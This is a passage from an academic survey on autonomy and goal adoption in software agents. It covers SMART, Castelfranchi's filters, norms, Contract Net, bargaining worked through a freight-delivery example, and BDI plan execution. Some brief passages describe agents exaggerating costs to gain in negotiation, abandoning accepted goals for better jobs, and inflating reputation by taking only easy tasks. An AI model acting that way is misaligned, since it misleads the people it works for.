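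Covrigaru and Lindsay still give some weight to where goals come from. They say that if a system has knowledge but no built-in goals, whatever it does is a reaction to goals set by an external agent, and those goals belong to that agent. A designer's goals can therefore become the system's own by being built in, but a user's goals cannot become its own through a command. This brings Covrigaru and Lindsay closer to Luck and d'Inverno than their slogan suggests, since both accounts require the agent to have either a motivation (in SMART) or a goal (for Covrigaru and Lindsay) before any request arrives.

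Their additional criteria include complexity, fluid movement, selective attention, robustness in varied surroundings, and freedom from direct reprogramming. They treat these as evidence that inclines an observer to see a system as autonomous, and say none is necessary. By the last criterion, B is somewhat more independent of A if A can teach it about the museum but cannot change its program directly.

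However, being able to choose among goals is different from being able to refuse them. Suppose B must take every order but can decide whether to do the Turin job or the Naples job first. B could meet Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard if it also had a condition to maintain, such as a reserve of fuel, but it would still have no social autonomy with respect to either customer.

### Strong, weak and graded autonomy

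Luck and colleagues hold what they call the strong view, in which autonomy is absolute because an agent either can generate goals or cannot. They contrast it with a weak view, common in practical work, which defines autonomy as independence from others and treats it as a matter of degree. Researchers who hold this second view can measure and adjust autonomy, for instance by an agent's share in making a decision. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a useful approximation to autonomy, but not as the same thing.

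Yamada (2025) uses the same labels differently in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, following the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. In this usage, an agent with weak autonomy can choose how to reach goals that others set, an ability Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy. An agent with strong autonomy sets its own goals and values, and can revise them. Yamada argues that standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, does not produce strong autonomy because people usually fix the reward in advance. The riveting robot has strong autonomy by Luck and colleagues' definition but probably not by Yamada's, because it cannot revise the motivations it started with.

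Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, uses neither label but holds that an agent's autonomy grows with the set of goals it can pursue. On this view, a car that can also overtake and handle junctions has much more autonomy than one that can only keep to its lane. This is a reasonable measure of versatility but a poor one of control. A transport-planning agent that handles fifty kinds of job and must accept them all would score higher than a courier's agent that handles one kind and turns down half the offers.

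Huber's measure is closer to social autonomy. He counts the layers of reasoning and representation that an outside influence must pass through, along the shortest route, to change an agent's goals. Each layer of reasoning gives the agent a chance to reject the influence. If A could write straight into B's list of goals, B would score zero. An infinite score would mean that nothing outside B could affect its goals, and Huber suggests that such an agent would probably be completely sociopathic. B scores higher if it examines A's request before adopting it as a goal, even if B's firm wrote the standards it uses to do so.

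### Autonomy as freedom from retained authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, makes autonomy depend on whether anyone still has authority over what the agent does. Ferreira calls the record of that authority a mandate. It says what the agent may do on someone's behalf, that person creates it by an act of authorisation, and the same person can revoke it. Writing Jₜ for the mandate at time t, an agent is

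- autonomous if Jₜ = ∅, so that no mandate is in force;
- delegated if Jₜ ≠ ∅.

An autonomous agent's goals can come from anywhere. It may have generated them, acquired them in training or been built with them, or someone may have transferred them to it completely, keeping no authority over them. An agent with an owner can also be autonomous, because the owner may be able to switch it off without having any mandate over its behaviour. But a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if it drives without help.

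An agent can therefore be autonomous in SMART but not for Ferreira, or the reverse. Suppose B generates goals from a motivation to keep the lorries busy, but the firm can revoke its authority at any time. B is autonomous in SMART and delegated for Ferreira. Suppose instead that a company builds an agent with one fixed goal and no motivations, releases it, and keeps no power to change or cancel that goal. The agent would be a server-agent in SMART. Ferreira would call it autonomous, provided it meets the paper's minimum conditions for being an agent, which include standing commitments, some judgement of what matters in a situation and the ability to revise its behaviour after feedback.

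This account fits ordinary concerns about control better than one based on the origin of goals, because a firm usually wants to know whether it can stop its agent. But an all-or-nothing test for a mandate leaves out whose authority is at issue. B's firm has authority over B, while A, an outside customer, has none until B accepts the job. Ferreira does make this distinction when defining an instruction, which must come from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. Any other message is only evidence about the situation, even if it is phrased as a command. If A writes "Collect the crate at nine", B learns that a museum wants a crate moved but has no obligation to the museum yet.

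### Can an agent refuse if all its goals come from others?

According to one argument, an agent with no goals of its own has no reason to refuse a job it could do, because an agent has a reason to refuse only if the job would damage or neglect one of its goals.

In his 2011 slides, Castelfranchi draws a related distinction between goals that someone writes into an agent, which give it no real choice, and orders and norms that it adopts. An agent could violate an order, so it needs some motive for following one.

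This argument seems right up to its last step. B needs a goal that A's request could damage, but that goal only has to be independent of A. Suppose the firm has told B to keep one lorry in Rome every Thursday for a hospital, and A asks for that lorry. B refuses because of the hospital job, which A cannot remove from B's list. All of B's goals came from the firm, yet A has no control over whether B takes the crate. Even Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from includes a fixed set of motives that a designer engineered, so a motive for accepting or refusing need not start with the agent.

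A standing constraint may be enough by itself. Sifakis distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can complete and set aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect continuously, such as keeping a bank balance above zero. An invariant goal like this gives B grounds to refuse A's job if B can't afford the fuel. In Ferreira's model, constraints rule out some actions before the agent compares the value of the others, so B would not have to weigh the museum's fee against the rule.

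In these cases, as with the courier's agent and its minimum fee, A must still bargain or go elsewhere, even though the firm has refused and B has only passed on the message. That fact concerns B's relation to the firm and makes no difference to A.

The argument is stronger when there is only one client. For example, the museum's own planner might get every goal from the museum, including an order to keep monthly transport costs below €5,000. It has spent €4,600 when the museum asks for a €900 delivery, and it declines. But the museum set the limit and can raise it, so the planner has no lasting control over whether it takes the job. Ferreira allows such an agent to ask for clarification when a request conflicts with a longer-term interest in its mandate. Asking would be useful, since the museum may have forgotten the limit, but the museum would still decide.

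An agent does not need to generate its own goals to be socially autonomous with respect to a client. Its goals can all come from others, as long as some come from a party other than the client and the client cannot change those goals.

### Which disagreements affect behaviour?

Most of the accounts would classify B differently while agreeing about what it does.

| Account | What makes an agent autonomous | Verdict on the freight firm's agent |
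|---|---|---|
| SMART | At least one motivation | Depends on whether "keep the lorries busy" is a motivation or a goal |
| Covrigaru and Lindsay | A choice among independent top-level goals, some of them homeostatic | Autonomous, if it can choose between orders and has a condition to maintain |
| Sifakis | A rich set of goals, by degree | More autonomous than an agent that drives one fixed route |
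| Yamada, strong form | Setting and revising its own goals and values | Not autonomous in this sense |
| Ferreira | No mandate in force | Delegated, because the firm can withdraw its authority |

If A asks for the hospital's lorry, B refuses in every row of the table. To that extent, the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means, and a designer who already knows how B handles requests would learn nothing more from settling it.

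Some of the underlying distinctions do predict different behaviour. If no requests arrive for a week, a server-agent that only responds to orders will wait, while an agent with a motivation to keep the lorries busy will look for customers. But the firm could get much the same result by giving B a standing goal of finding work whenever half the fleet is idle. An observer who saw B contacting galleries before any request came could tell that it did more than respond to orders, but not whether it was acting on a motivation or a delegated goal.

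An agent that follows fixed rules may also refuse different requests from one that weighs goals. Suppose A offers ten times the usual fee for the Thursday lorry. B will refuse if it has an absolute rule to reserve the lorry, but it may accept and hire a replacement if it weighs the hospital's custom against profit. A might also ask for something the firm never foresaw, such as a list of other customers' shipments. If B has only rules against particular jobs, it might hand over the list, but the goal of keeping its customers' trust would give it a reason to refuse. The firm could have supplied the rule or the goal in both cases, so B's behaviour depends on which rules and goals it has, not on where they came from.

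Retained authority matters when, for example, the firm cancels B's mandate. If B has only adopted the firm's goals, it should then drop them. An autonomous agent in SMART would stop only if stopping served its motivations. In *Autonomy* (a short paper, not the longer one with the same main title written with Munroe), Luck and d'Inverno accept that on the strong view nobody can control an agent's autonomy from outside. A designer can only choose motivations that guide the agent from within, which could include one for obeying the firm. They warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, where independence from the user or designer may be highly undesirable.

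## How does an agent decide whether to accept, refuse or renegotiate a goal?

When A asks B to move the crate to Turin by Friday, B has to decide which parts of the message to believe and whether the job is worth doing. B then has to answer, and its possible answers depend on the rules that A and B follow when they exchange messages. Some rules let B say only yes or no, while others let it propose a different goal.

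### Two filters between a message and a goal

In Castelfranchi's 1995 design, one filter controls what an agent believes and another controls which goals it adopts. Suppose A, a museum, writes to B, "Please have this crate in Turin by Friday. It weighs 80 kilos, and we pay on delivery." B uses the belief filter to decide which of these statements to accept. It may believe that A wants the crate moved but doubt the weight, because the last crate it collected there was heavier than the paperwork stated. B uses the goal filter to decide whether to adopt A's goal, since it can believe that A wants the crate in Turin without wanting it there itself.

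Relevance, credibility and introspective competence protect the agent's control over its beliefs. B can ignore a remark about the painter's childhood as irrelevant to haulage, and it can reject the stated weight as not credible. Introspective competence is an agent's knowledge of its own mind. If A tells B "You want this job", B can check that against its actual goals.

Castelfranchi also holds that beliefs are not negotiable, a principle he calls Pascal's law. One agent cannot change another's beliefs with promises or threats. If A offered B €50 to believe that the crate weighs 80 kilos, B could take the money and claim to believe it, but the payment would give B no evidence about the weight.

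Promises and threats can still change B's goals, because they change what B expects to happen. An offer of €420 for the delivery gives B the belief that moving the crate would bring in €420, which may be a reason to adopt A's goal. A can therefore influence B's goals only indirectly, and only if its promise passes the belief filter. If the museum has left its last three bills unpaid, the offer may have no effect.

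At the goal filter, the agent adopts another's goal only if it believes that doing so serves a goal it already has. This is instrumental goal adoption, which Castelfranchi calls "self-interested", although the goal it serves need not be selfish. B might take the crate to earn money, to keep a regular customer or to help preserve Italian paintings.

The principle excludes a program that copies every incoming request into its list of goals, although it can look empty because, after the event, one can nearly always name some goal that an accepted job served. It also predicts that B's answer will change when its other goals do. Suppose B wants the crate only to fill a half-empty lorry, and another customer takes the space before Tuesday. B should accept on Monday and decline on Tuesday, while a program that copies requests would accept on both days.

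### Adoption by objects, servers and autonomous agents

Many things that serve a client's goal have no filters of this kind. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, describe three cases, using the SMART definitions, in which an agent is autonomous only if it has motivations:

- Anne pours tea into a cup that nobody is using. The cup was a neutral object, and it becomes an agent with the goal of holding her tea. She doesn't have to consult anyone.
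- Bill wants a cup for his tea, but Anne is using it as a paperweight, so it is already a server-agent. He can try to share it, persuade Anne to release it, or simply take it. Taking it may start an argument with Anne.
- Anne asks Bill to help her move a table. Bill is an autonomous agent, so she has to persuade him or negotiate with him, and he may refuse.

If Bill negotiates at all, he does so with Anne, whose goal the cup is serving, and never with the cup. Similarly, if A wanted a museum van that the education department had booked, A could put the crate in beside the school exhibits, ask the department to give up the booking, or take the keys. None of these involves the consent of the van, or of any software that drives it and only follows bookings.

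Luck and d'Inverno say that autonomous agents adopt goals voluntarily, while non-autonomous agents must adopt them. They allow for one exception, in which Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him against a door to keep out the draught. An observer could ascribe to Bill the goal of stopping the draught even though he never adopted it, but Luck and d'Inverno would not call this cooperation.

In their verbal account, an autonomous agent helps another if it gets some motivational benefit from doing so. Their formal condition is stricter. Let gs be the set of goals that the client wants the agent to adopt, goalbase the agent's store of known goals, and satisfy(gs) the benefit to the agent's motivations of achieving gs. The agent adopts gs only if

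¬∃ hs ⊆ goalbase, with hs ≠ gs, such that satisfy(hs) > satisfy(gs)

The formal condition requires that no other set of goals the agent knows of would serve its motivations better. Suppose the Turin crate is worth 3 to B, and a Naples order that needs the same lorry is worth 5. B would benefit from taking the crate, so it passes the verbal test, but it fails the formal one because the Naples order is worth more. The formal condition seems closer to how a freight firm would behave, since A has to offer B more than B's best alternative is worth, not just more than the cost of fuel.

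An autonomous agent can drop an adopted goal on similar grounds. If Bill agrees to move the table and Anne then ruins another arrangement that matters to him, he may abandon her goal, provided that doing so is now his most beneficial option. The specification includes no separate penalty for breaking a promise, so B could accept the crate on Monday and leave it in Rome on Thursday because a better job had come in. A would want more assurance than B's current preferences provide, and norms and contracts can supply it.

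### Norms, authority and earlier commitments

A norm prescribes how agents ought to behave in a given situation. In her doctoral thesis, *Social Power and Norms*, Lopez y Lopez (2003) rejects agents that always comply with norms and obey authorities as unsuitable for open societies, where different people design the agents, norms change often, and complying with a norm may damage an agent's own goals. Her agents instead use their goals and motivations to decide when to comply with a norm, and when to recognise an authority and obey its orders.

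An agent makes this decision when it accepts a norm and again whenever the norm applies. B's firm might join a freight association to get access to its trains, and in doing so accept a norm that members must carry urgent museum loads at a fixed price. Suppose that on a busy day the fixed price for one of these loads is €30 below B's cost, and the fine for refusing is €80. Without the norm B would turn the job down, but now it loses less by taking it. If the fine were only €20, B might refuse and pay. B can still refuse under the norm, but the fine changes how much refusing costs. Lopez y Lopez accepts that agents that can reason about norms in this way will sometimes break them.

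Her agents also have to recognise the limits of an authority's power, so that others cannot abuse that power. For example, the association may be entitled to tell B how to pack a painting but not which customers to serve. B should then follow the packing order but can ignore an order to drop the museum as a customer.

Lopez y Lopez divides the reasons for adopting another agent's goal into two groups. Reasons that come from the agents' circumstances include threats, exchange, support and reciprocation. Reasons that come from an institution include subordination, punishment, rewards and benefits. B might carry the crate because the museum will store some of B's equipment in return, because the museum helped B last winter, or because the association rewards members who take urgent loads.

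Threats are an awkward case for instrumental adoption. If A threatens to tell every gallery in Italy that B damages paintings, B might carry the crate at a loss to protect its reputation. A has changed only B's beliefs about the consequences of refusing, and B has adopted the goal because it serves another of B's own goals, so both of Castelfranchi's filters have worked as designed. B could still have refused, but few people would say it took the job freely.

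Earlier agreements also narrow the choice. Panzarasa and Jennings, in *Negotiation and Joint Commitments in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat negotiation as a process that starts from a joint commitment to a goal and ends in a joint commitment to a plan for reaching it. In their example, a buyer and a seller are already committed to exchanging goods for payment, so they negotiate the price, time, place, quality and guarantees, but not whether to trade.

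In this theory, negotiation can start only if at least one member of the group believes the group could carry out some plan. That agent then judges the plan to be either the only way to reach the goal or the best of several. If B thinks Thursday's freight train is the only way to reach Turin by Friday, A and B have no choice of route to discuss. If a lorry would also arrive in time, they can argue about which to use.

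This describes B well once its firm has signed a one-year contract with the museum, but it is less convincing for a first enquiry. A and B might exchange five offers and then part without agreeing, and it would be strange to say that they had been jointly committed to the delivery all along. Panzarasa and Jennings do not address how the first commitment comes about, which is the stage when B decides whether to take on the goal.

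### Requests and bids

In the simplest exchange, one agent sends a request and the other replies with "agree" or "refuse". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, defined these messages in the early 2000s. An agent that agrees later reports that it has finished the job or failed. A refusal includes a reason, and an agreement can include a condition, such as "once the loading bay is open".

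B cannot change the goal in this exchange. If B refuses because Friday delivery is too expensive, A may infer that Saturday would be cheaper and send a second request. In that case A has changed the goal, and B has only given it a reason to.

The Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, lets several contractors compete. It has three main steps:

1. The client announces a task. The announcement describes the task, states who is eligible, specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline for bids.
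2. Each contractor that receives the announcement decides whether to bid.
3. The client compares the bids and awards the contract.

A might invite insured carriers to submit prices by noon on Monday for delivering an 80-kilo crate from Rome to Turin by Friday. If B bids €460, a rival bids €450 and a third carrier doesn't reply, A will probably choose the rival. The roles are not fixed, so if B had won, it could have announced the rail journey as its own task and collected bids from train operators.

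In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that systems will have to coordinate agents by negotiation, because agents have goals that the allocation of work and resources can help or harm. An operating system, by contrast, decides when each ordinary process may use the processor, and the processes have no part in the decision. Foster expects agents to bring this change to computing more widely, and cites the Contract Net as a precedent.

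B can decline an announced task by not bidding, and it can name a price if the announcement asks for one. It can change the date only if A has left it open. If A had written "state your earliest date and your price", B could have bid for Saturday. A contractor's influence over the goal therefore depends on how much of it the client fixed before inviting bids.

Where an award binds the bidder, B also has to decide whether it is willing to take a job when it bids, before it knows whether it will get the job. Suppose B has one lorry free on Friday and receives two announcements that would each need it. If B bids for both jobs, it may win both and have to let one client down, but if it bids for only one, it may get neither.

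### Bargaining over the date as well as the price

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's monotonic concession protocol, from their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), lets two agents make counter-offers. In each round, both propose a deal at the same time. If either agent finds the other's proposal at least as good for itself as its own, they have an agreement. Otherwise, each can repeat its proposal or concede by offering something the other prefers to its previous offer. The protocol is called monotonic because neither agent can return to an offer that is worse for the other. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

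A deal can include a date as well as a price, so B can use a counter-offer to propose a different goal.

| Exchange | How B can respond | Can B change the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agree or refuse, with a condition or reason | No, although its reason may lead A to send a new request |
| Contract Net | Bid or decline to bid | Only where the announcement leaves part of the goal open |
| Monotonic concession | Accept, concede or repeat its offer | Yes, if the parts of the goal are among the terms of the deal |

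Suppose the museum prefers to receive the crate on Friday but would accept Saturday. B would have to send a lorry specially on Friday, but already has one going to Turin on Saturday. If A and B make no deal, both gain 0.

| | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Value of delivery to A | €600 | €500 |
| Cost of delivery to B | €400 | €250 |
| Joint gain | €200 | €250 |

The joint gain is the value to A minus the cost to B. The price does not affect it, because B receives whatever A pays. Moving the delivery to Saturday reduces the value to A by €100 and the cost to B by €150, so the two have €50 more to divide.

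A first offers €420 for Friday. A would gain 600 − 420 = €180, and B would gain 420 − 400 = €20. B proposes Saturday for €400, which would give A €100 and B €150. Each prefers its own offer, so at least one of them has to concede to reach a deal.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin use a rule from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen to decide which one. Each agent calculates its risk, the share of the gain in its own offer that it would lose by accepting the other's:

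risk = (gain from own offer − gain from other's offer) / gain from own offer

- A's risk is (180 − 100) / 180 = 0.44.
- B's risk is (150 − 20) / 150 = 0.87.

These numbers are also the highest chance of a breakdown that each agent should tolerate to hold out for its own offer. If A refuses to move, and the talks collapse with probability q but B otherwise gives in, A can expect to gain €180(1 − q). This is more than the €100 it would get by accepting B's offer only if q is below 0.44. B can tolerate a chance of up to 0.87 because it would gain little by accepting A's offer, and so has less to lose from a breakdown. The agent with the lower risk concedes, and here that is A.

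How far should A move? In the strategy that Rosenschein and Zlotkin propose, an agent makes the smallest concession that passes the pressure to concede to the other side. A little algebra shows what this requires. A's risk is lower than B's exactly when

(A's gain × B's gain under B's offer) > (A's gain × B's gain under A's offer)

so the agent whose offer has the smaller product of gains has to concede. A's offer has a product of 180 × 20 = 3,600, and B's has a product of 100 × 150 = 15,000. A therefore needs an offer with a product above 15,000. No price for Friday will do, since even the best one, €500, gives each agent €100 and a product of only 10,000. A has to give up Friday.

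For delivery on Saturday at a price p, the product is

(500 − p)(p − 250) = 15,625 − (p − 375)²

It is largest when the price p is €375, and falls as p moves away from €375. In whole euros, A's smallest sufficient concession is to offer €351. B's €400 is now further from €375 than A's offer is, so B has to concede and moves to €398.

| Offer | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Friday at €420 | 180 | 20 | 3,600 |
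| B: Saturday at €400 | 100 | 150 | 15,000 |
| A: Saturday at €351 | 149 | 101 | 15,049 |
| B: Saturday at €398 | 102 | 148 | 15,096 |
| Agreement: Saturday at €375 | 125 | 125 | 15,625 |

A keeps raising its price and B keeps lowering its own, in small steps, until they meet at €375 and each gains €125. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so splitting Saturday's €250 evenly gives the largest product of their gains possible that day. It is also larger than any product possible on Friday, when there is only €200 to split. The mathematician John Nash had earlier shown that maximising this product is the only solution to a two-person bargain that meets a short list of conditions, including that the parties leave no mutual gain unused and that the solution treats them symmetrically.

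The delivery day has changed as well as the price. A began with the goal of having the crate in Turin by Friday, and B has adopted the goal of having it there by Saturday. B could not have changed the day by replying to a simple request or by bidding for a job with a fixed date.

The calculation generously assumes that each agent knows the other's figures, which both need to work out who should concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin also normally restrict offers to deals that cannot be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. That would rule out A's opening offer, because both agents would have preferred Saturday at €310, which would have given A €190 and B €60. A could have known this only if it knew B's costs.

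If the figures are private, B has a reason to exaggerate its cost. Suppose it claims that the Saturday run costs €280 instead of €250. The price that maximises the product of the apparent gains is then €390, halfway between €280 and A's value of €500. B's real gain rises from €125 to €140, and A's falls from €125 to €110. A might suspect this, but the protocol gives it no way to check.

A also needs permission to give up Friday. The museum's staff may have let A negotiate the price but not the date, perhaps because they have already booked the people who will hang the picture. Foster says that existing programming abstractions leave open, among other questions, who may create or modify a goal. He also distinguishes an agent's capability from its authority. Here, A may be able to send "Saturday is fine" without having the authority to agree to Saturday.

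### The 2026 proposal for negotiated delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues combine Contract Net-style bidding with discussion in ordinary language. Clients would advertise tasks on decentralised markets, and agents or people would submit competing bids. Agents based on large language models could discuss the specification and constraints with the client before it formally accepts a bid. B could ask why the crate has to arrive on Friday, learn that nobody will hang the picture until Monday, and suggest Saturday. For tasks that do not fit into a single bid, agents could negotiate over several rounds.

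The client and contractor would then record their agreement in a smart contract, a program that carries out some of the terms automatically. To protect both sides, the contract would compensate the contractor if the client cancels the task, and allow renegotiation if something unforeseen happens outside either party's control. The parties would also agree before work begins on how the client will monitor progress and what private data it can see.

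A renegotiation clause can leave both sides better off than enforcing the original terms would. Suppose A and B have agreed on a Saturday delivery for €375, but a rail strike on Friday night makes lorries scarce and raises B's cost from €250 to €520, more than the €500 the delivery is worth to A. If A insists on delivery, A gains €125 and B loses €145. If B instead pays A €135 to cancel, each is €10 better off than with the delivery. Under the rule that an autonomous agent drops a goal whenever that benefits it most, B could have left the crate in Rome and paid nothing.

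Tomašev and colleagues also suggest penalties for contractors that default, such as covering any increase in price if the client has to auction the job again. For example, if B abandoned its €375 job and the next carrier charged €430, B would owe A €55. The contract could also name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first one misses a deadline.

Existing systems provide only some of this. Tomašev and colleagues find that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has no built-in, structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before the parties commit. Agents can negotiate in free text, but the paper describes this as brittle and a hindrance to reliable automation. This criticism is in some tension with the paper's strong support for natural-language discussion. Agents could discuss a job freely and then record the result in a fixed format, but the format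 would have to cover whatever they had changed.

One of the paper's suggested extensions would partly support renegotiation. The client would broadcast a request for quotes, and each interested agent would reply with a signed bid that gives its estimated cost and duration, a privacy guarantee, a deposit to back its reputation and an expiry time. B could use the duration field to show that it would arrive on Saturday. The sample bid has no field for a changed goal, such as delivery to a depot outside Turin instead of the gallery door.

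Another extension would have the client state in advance what evidence it will accept that the contractor has done the job. If A required a signed temperature record for the whole journey and B's lorries had no temperature loggers, B would have to decline before A awarded the contract, even if it could deliver the crate safely, because it could not prove that the crate had stayed cool.

The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, and it calls its protocol extensions "merely illustrative". It does not measure whether agents that discussed a job first would reach better agreements, or whether the clauses would still work if a contractor lied about its costs. Experiments on how well language models negotiate are a separate body of evidence.

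### Is a contractor that can refuse less useful to its client?

A client might reasonably prefer an agent that does what it is told. In the bargaining example, A would have gained €180 if it could have imposed its opening offer of Friday at €420, but it gains only €125 from its agreement with B. B's power to refuse therefore costs A €55, although it raises the joint gain from €200 to €250. A is right to object if it cares only about this delivery.

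However, A can do better by finding another carrier than by demanding obedience. Suppose a rival offers to deliver the crate on Friday for €450. A would gain €150 from that offer, so it will make a deal with B only if it gains more than that. That leaves €100 of Saturday's €250 joint gain to bargain over. If A and B split it equally, they agree on a price of €300, from which A gains €200 and B gains €50. A is better off than with its opening offer, and B is still free to refuse.

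Refusals also have drawbacks that these figures don't include. Negotiating takes time and computing power, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this overhead could exceed the value of a short, predictable and unimportant task. They would let such tasks skip the procedure. They also note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A freight agent may have earned a perfect record by turning down every fragile painting, and a client that relied on the record would learn little about how the agent handles difficult work.

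To limit errors and harm, the paper recommends that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them, and that they reject malicious ones. It borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. When each agent's zone is wide, a small misunderstanding can travel down a whole chain of delegation. For example, agent A might ask agent B to ship a crate without mentioning that it contains a painting on wood. B then books an unheated wagon, and the rail operator's agent loads the crate, without either asking a question that could have saved the painting.

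One could argue that an agent doesn't need the power to refuse a goal, because it could point out the problem and then do as the client decides. This is often enough for an agent with a single client. For example, a museum's own transport planner can query a request that would break its spending limit. The museum can then correct a mistake without giving the planner the right to overrule it.

Telling the client about a problem with a request does not help if the request is malicious, because the client already knows about the problem. For example, if A asks B to take a stolen painting out of the country, B does not protect anyone by warning A and then doing it.

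Obedience is also inadequate when a contractor has several clients. If the museum and the hospital both want B's only lorry on Thursday, B can't obey both. If B promises the lorry to both, it will have to fail one of them on the day. If it can refuse the museum on Monday, the museum has three days to find another carrier.

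## How does an agent choose its means, and how far may it depart from the request?

Once B has agreed to get the crate to Turin by Friday, it has to choose how. A BDI agent makes this choice by a procedure that a programmer can inspect step by step. BDI systems differ in detail, but Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, describe a generic interpreter modelled on the traditional ones. The interpreter is the program that runs the agent in a loop.

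### From the request to the first action

The interpreter works with the agent's beliefs, a queue of events, a library of plans and a set of current intentions. Meneguzzi and de Silva's example is an agent that has to get to the office. It can drive if it has a car, cycle if it has a bicycle, or walk. B's library might contain three plans that respond to a new delivery goal:

| Plan | Condition | Steps |
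|---|---|---|
| Road | A lorry is free before the deadline | Load, drive, unload |
| Rail | A train with space leaves before the deadline | Book, get the crate to the terminal, load, collect |
| Air | The crate fits in the hold and the customer allows flying | Book, get the crate to the airport, load, collect |

B deals with A's job as follows:

1. An event arrives. The goal "deliver the crate to Turin" enters the queue.
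2. B retrieves the relevant plans, which are those whose invocation condition matches the event. All three delivery plans match, and B fills in "crate" and "Turin". Its plan for chasing unpaid bills does not match.
3. B keeps the applicable plans, which are those whose condition follows from its beliefs. It believes that every lorry is out until Friday night, so it sets the road plan aside.
4. B chooses one of the remaining plans, say rail, which becomes an intention.
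5. B takes the next step of an intention. If the step is an action, such as booking space, B performs it. If it is a subgoal, such as getting the crate to the terminal, B adds it to the queue as a new event and finds a plan for it in the same way.
6. If a step fails, B may look for another plan.

Most of B's goal autonomy lies in the fourth step, where the generic interpreter picks an option. In AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, the designer supplies the function that makes this choice, as Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) explain in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. If the function always takes the first plan on the list, B's choice of transport reflects only the order in which someone wrote the plans.

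A better function would compare them. Suppose rail costs €140 and arrives on time in 90 per cent of cases, while air costs €200 and arrives on time in 98 per cent. If a late delivery costs €600, the expected cost is 140 + 0.1 × 600 = €200 for rail and 200 + 0.02 × 600 = €212 for air, so B should choose rail. If a late delivery costs €1,000, the expected costs are €240 and €220, so B should choose air. Traditional BDI interpreters cannot make this comparison because they have no model of how likely a plan is to fail, although Meneguzzi and de Silva discuss ways to add one. B also needs to know what lateness would cost A. If B counts only a €100 penalty it would pay itself, it will choose rail in both cases.

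The loop has no step for deciding whether to serve A. In Bordini and colleagues' version, a goal delegated by another agent enters the queue like a goal that B had from the start. It becomes an intention once B finds an applicable plan, unless B believes the goal is already achieved. An agent that runs only this loop can have goal autonomy but has no social autonomy. A designer could add social autonomy by putting Castelfranchi's goal filter in front of the queue, or by writing a plan that begins by negotiating with the client.

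### When a plan fails

If the railway cancels B's train on Wednesday, a traditional BDI agent concludes by default that the goal is unachievable. More recent interpreters, such as JACK and Jason, can try the other plans in the library. The road plan, which B set aside on Monday, is now applicable if one of B's lorries has come back early.

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, ask how long an agent should persist with a plan that is stuck. In their example, a thirsty agent sets out to buy a can of soda, but the shop has only bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst as soon as it cannot take the next step. An agent written in CAN, a later language, may wait indefinitely for soda. Sardina and Padgham want the agent to give up on the soda and buy water, so their own language lets an agent abandon its current plan only when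 it has another it can act on. Otherwise the agent waits, since the obstacle may be temporary. By this rule, B would switch to the lorry on Wednesday if one was free, and otherwise keep its rail plan in case the railway restored the train.

They also describe three kinds of commitment to a goal. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes is impossible, and an open-minded agent drops a goal when the original reason for it is gone. A contractor that has adopted a client's goal needs to be open-minded, because adoption lasts only as long as the client has the goal. If A cancels the exhibition on Wednesday, delivery by Friday is still possible, so a single-minded B would take the crate to Turin anyway.

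BDI agents leave many choices until the last moment. B need not choose a driver until it has to get the crate to the terminal, and can then use its latest information about who is free. However, the basic loop does not look ahead, so a choice that seems good now can spoil a later step. Meneguzzi and de Silva give the example of an agent that books the cheapest flight for a holiday, lands at a remote airport, and spends so much on a taxi that it cannot afford the hotel.

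B could make the same mistake with trains. Suppose it can spend €250 in total. The cheapest train costs €90 but stops at a distant terminal, from which a van to the gallery costs €210. Another train costs €140 and needs only a €60 van. The trip costs €300 with the cheapest train, which is over budget, and €200 with the more expensive one. B can avoid the error by adding up the full cost of each route before it books anything.

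Meneguzzi and de Silva list four situations in which looking ahead is useful: when unnecessary steps would use up important resources, when the agent cannot undo a step, when acting takes longer than thinking, and when steps have unwanted side effects. All four can arise when B moves a painting across Italy.

Another weakness, according to Bordini and colleagues, is that plan libraries are usually flat lists. A subgoal such as "find overnight storage" triggers the same plans whether B is carrying a painting or a box of catalogues, although the painting needs a heated, guarded room. They propose putting the plans for a subgoal inside the plan for the main goal, so that B searches for storage in a way that suits the delivery.

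### Steps to run and states to reach

In most BDI languages, a goal is procedural. "Deliver the crate" is a label that triggers certain plans, and the agent assumes it has achieved the goal when one of them finishes. If B's driver leaves the crate at the gallery's old address, B still reports success because every step of the road plan has succeeded. Meneguzzi and de Silva call this a silent failure.

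A declarative goal instead describes a state to reach. CAN and its successors write such a goal as

Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f)

where φₛ is the success condition, P is the program the agent runs to achieve it, and φ_f is a condition under which the goal fails. For the crate, φₛ might be "the crate is in the Turin gallery", P the road plan, and φ_f "Friday has passed, or A has cancelled". If P finishes and φₛ is still false, B tries again. If φₛ becomes true early, perhaps because the gallery sent its own van to meet the lorry, B stops at once. If φ_f becomes true, B gives up.

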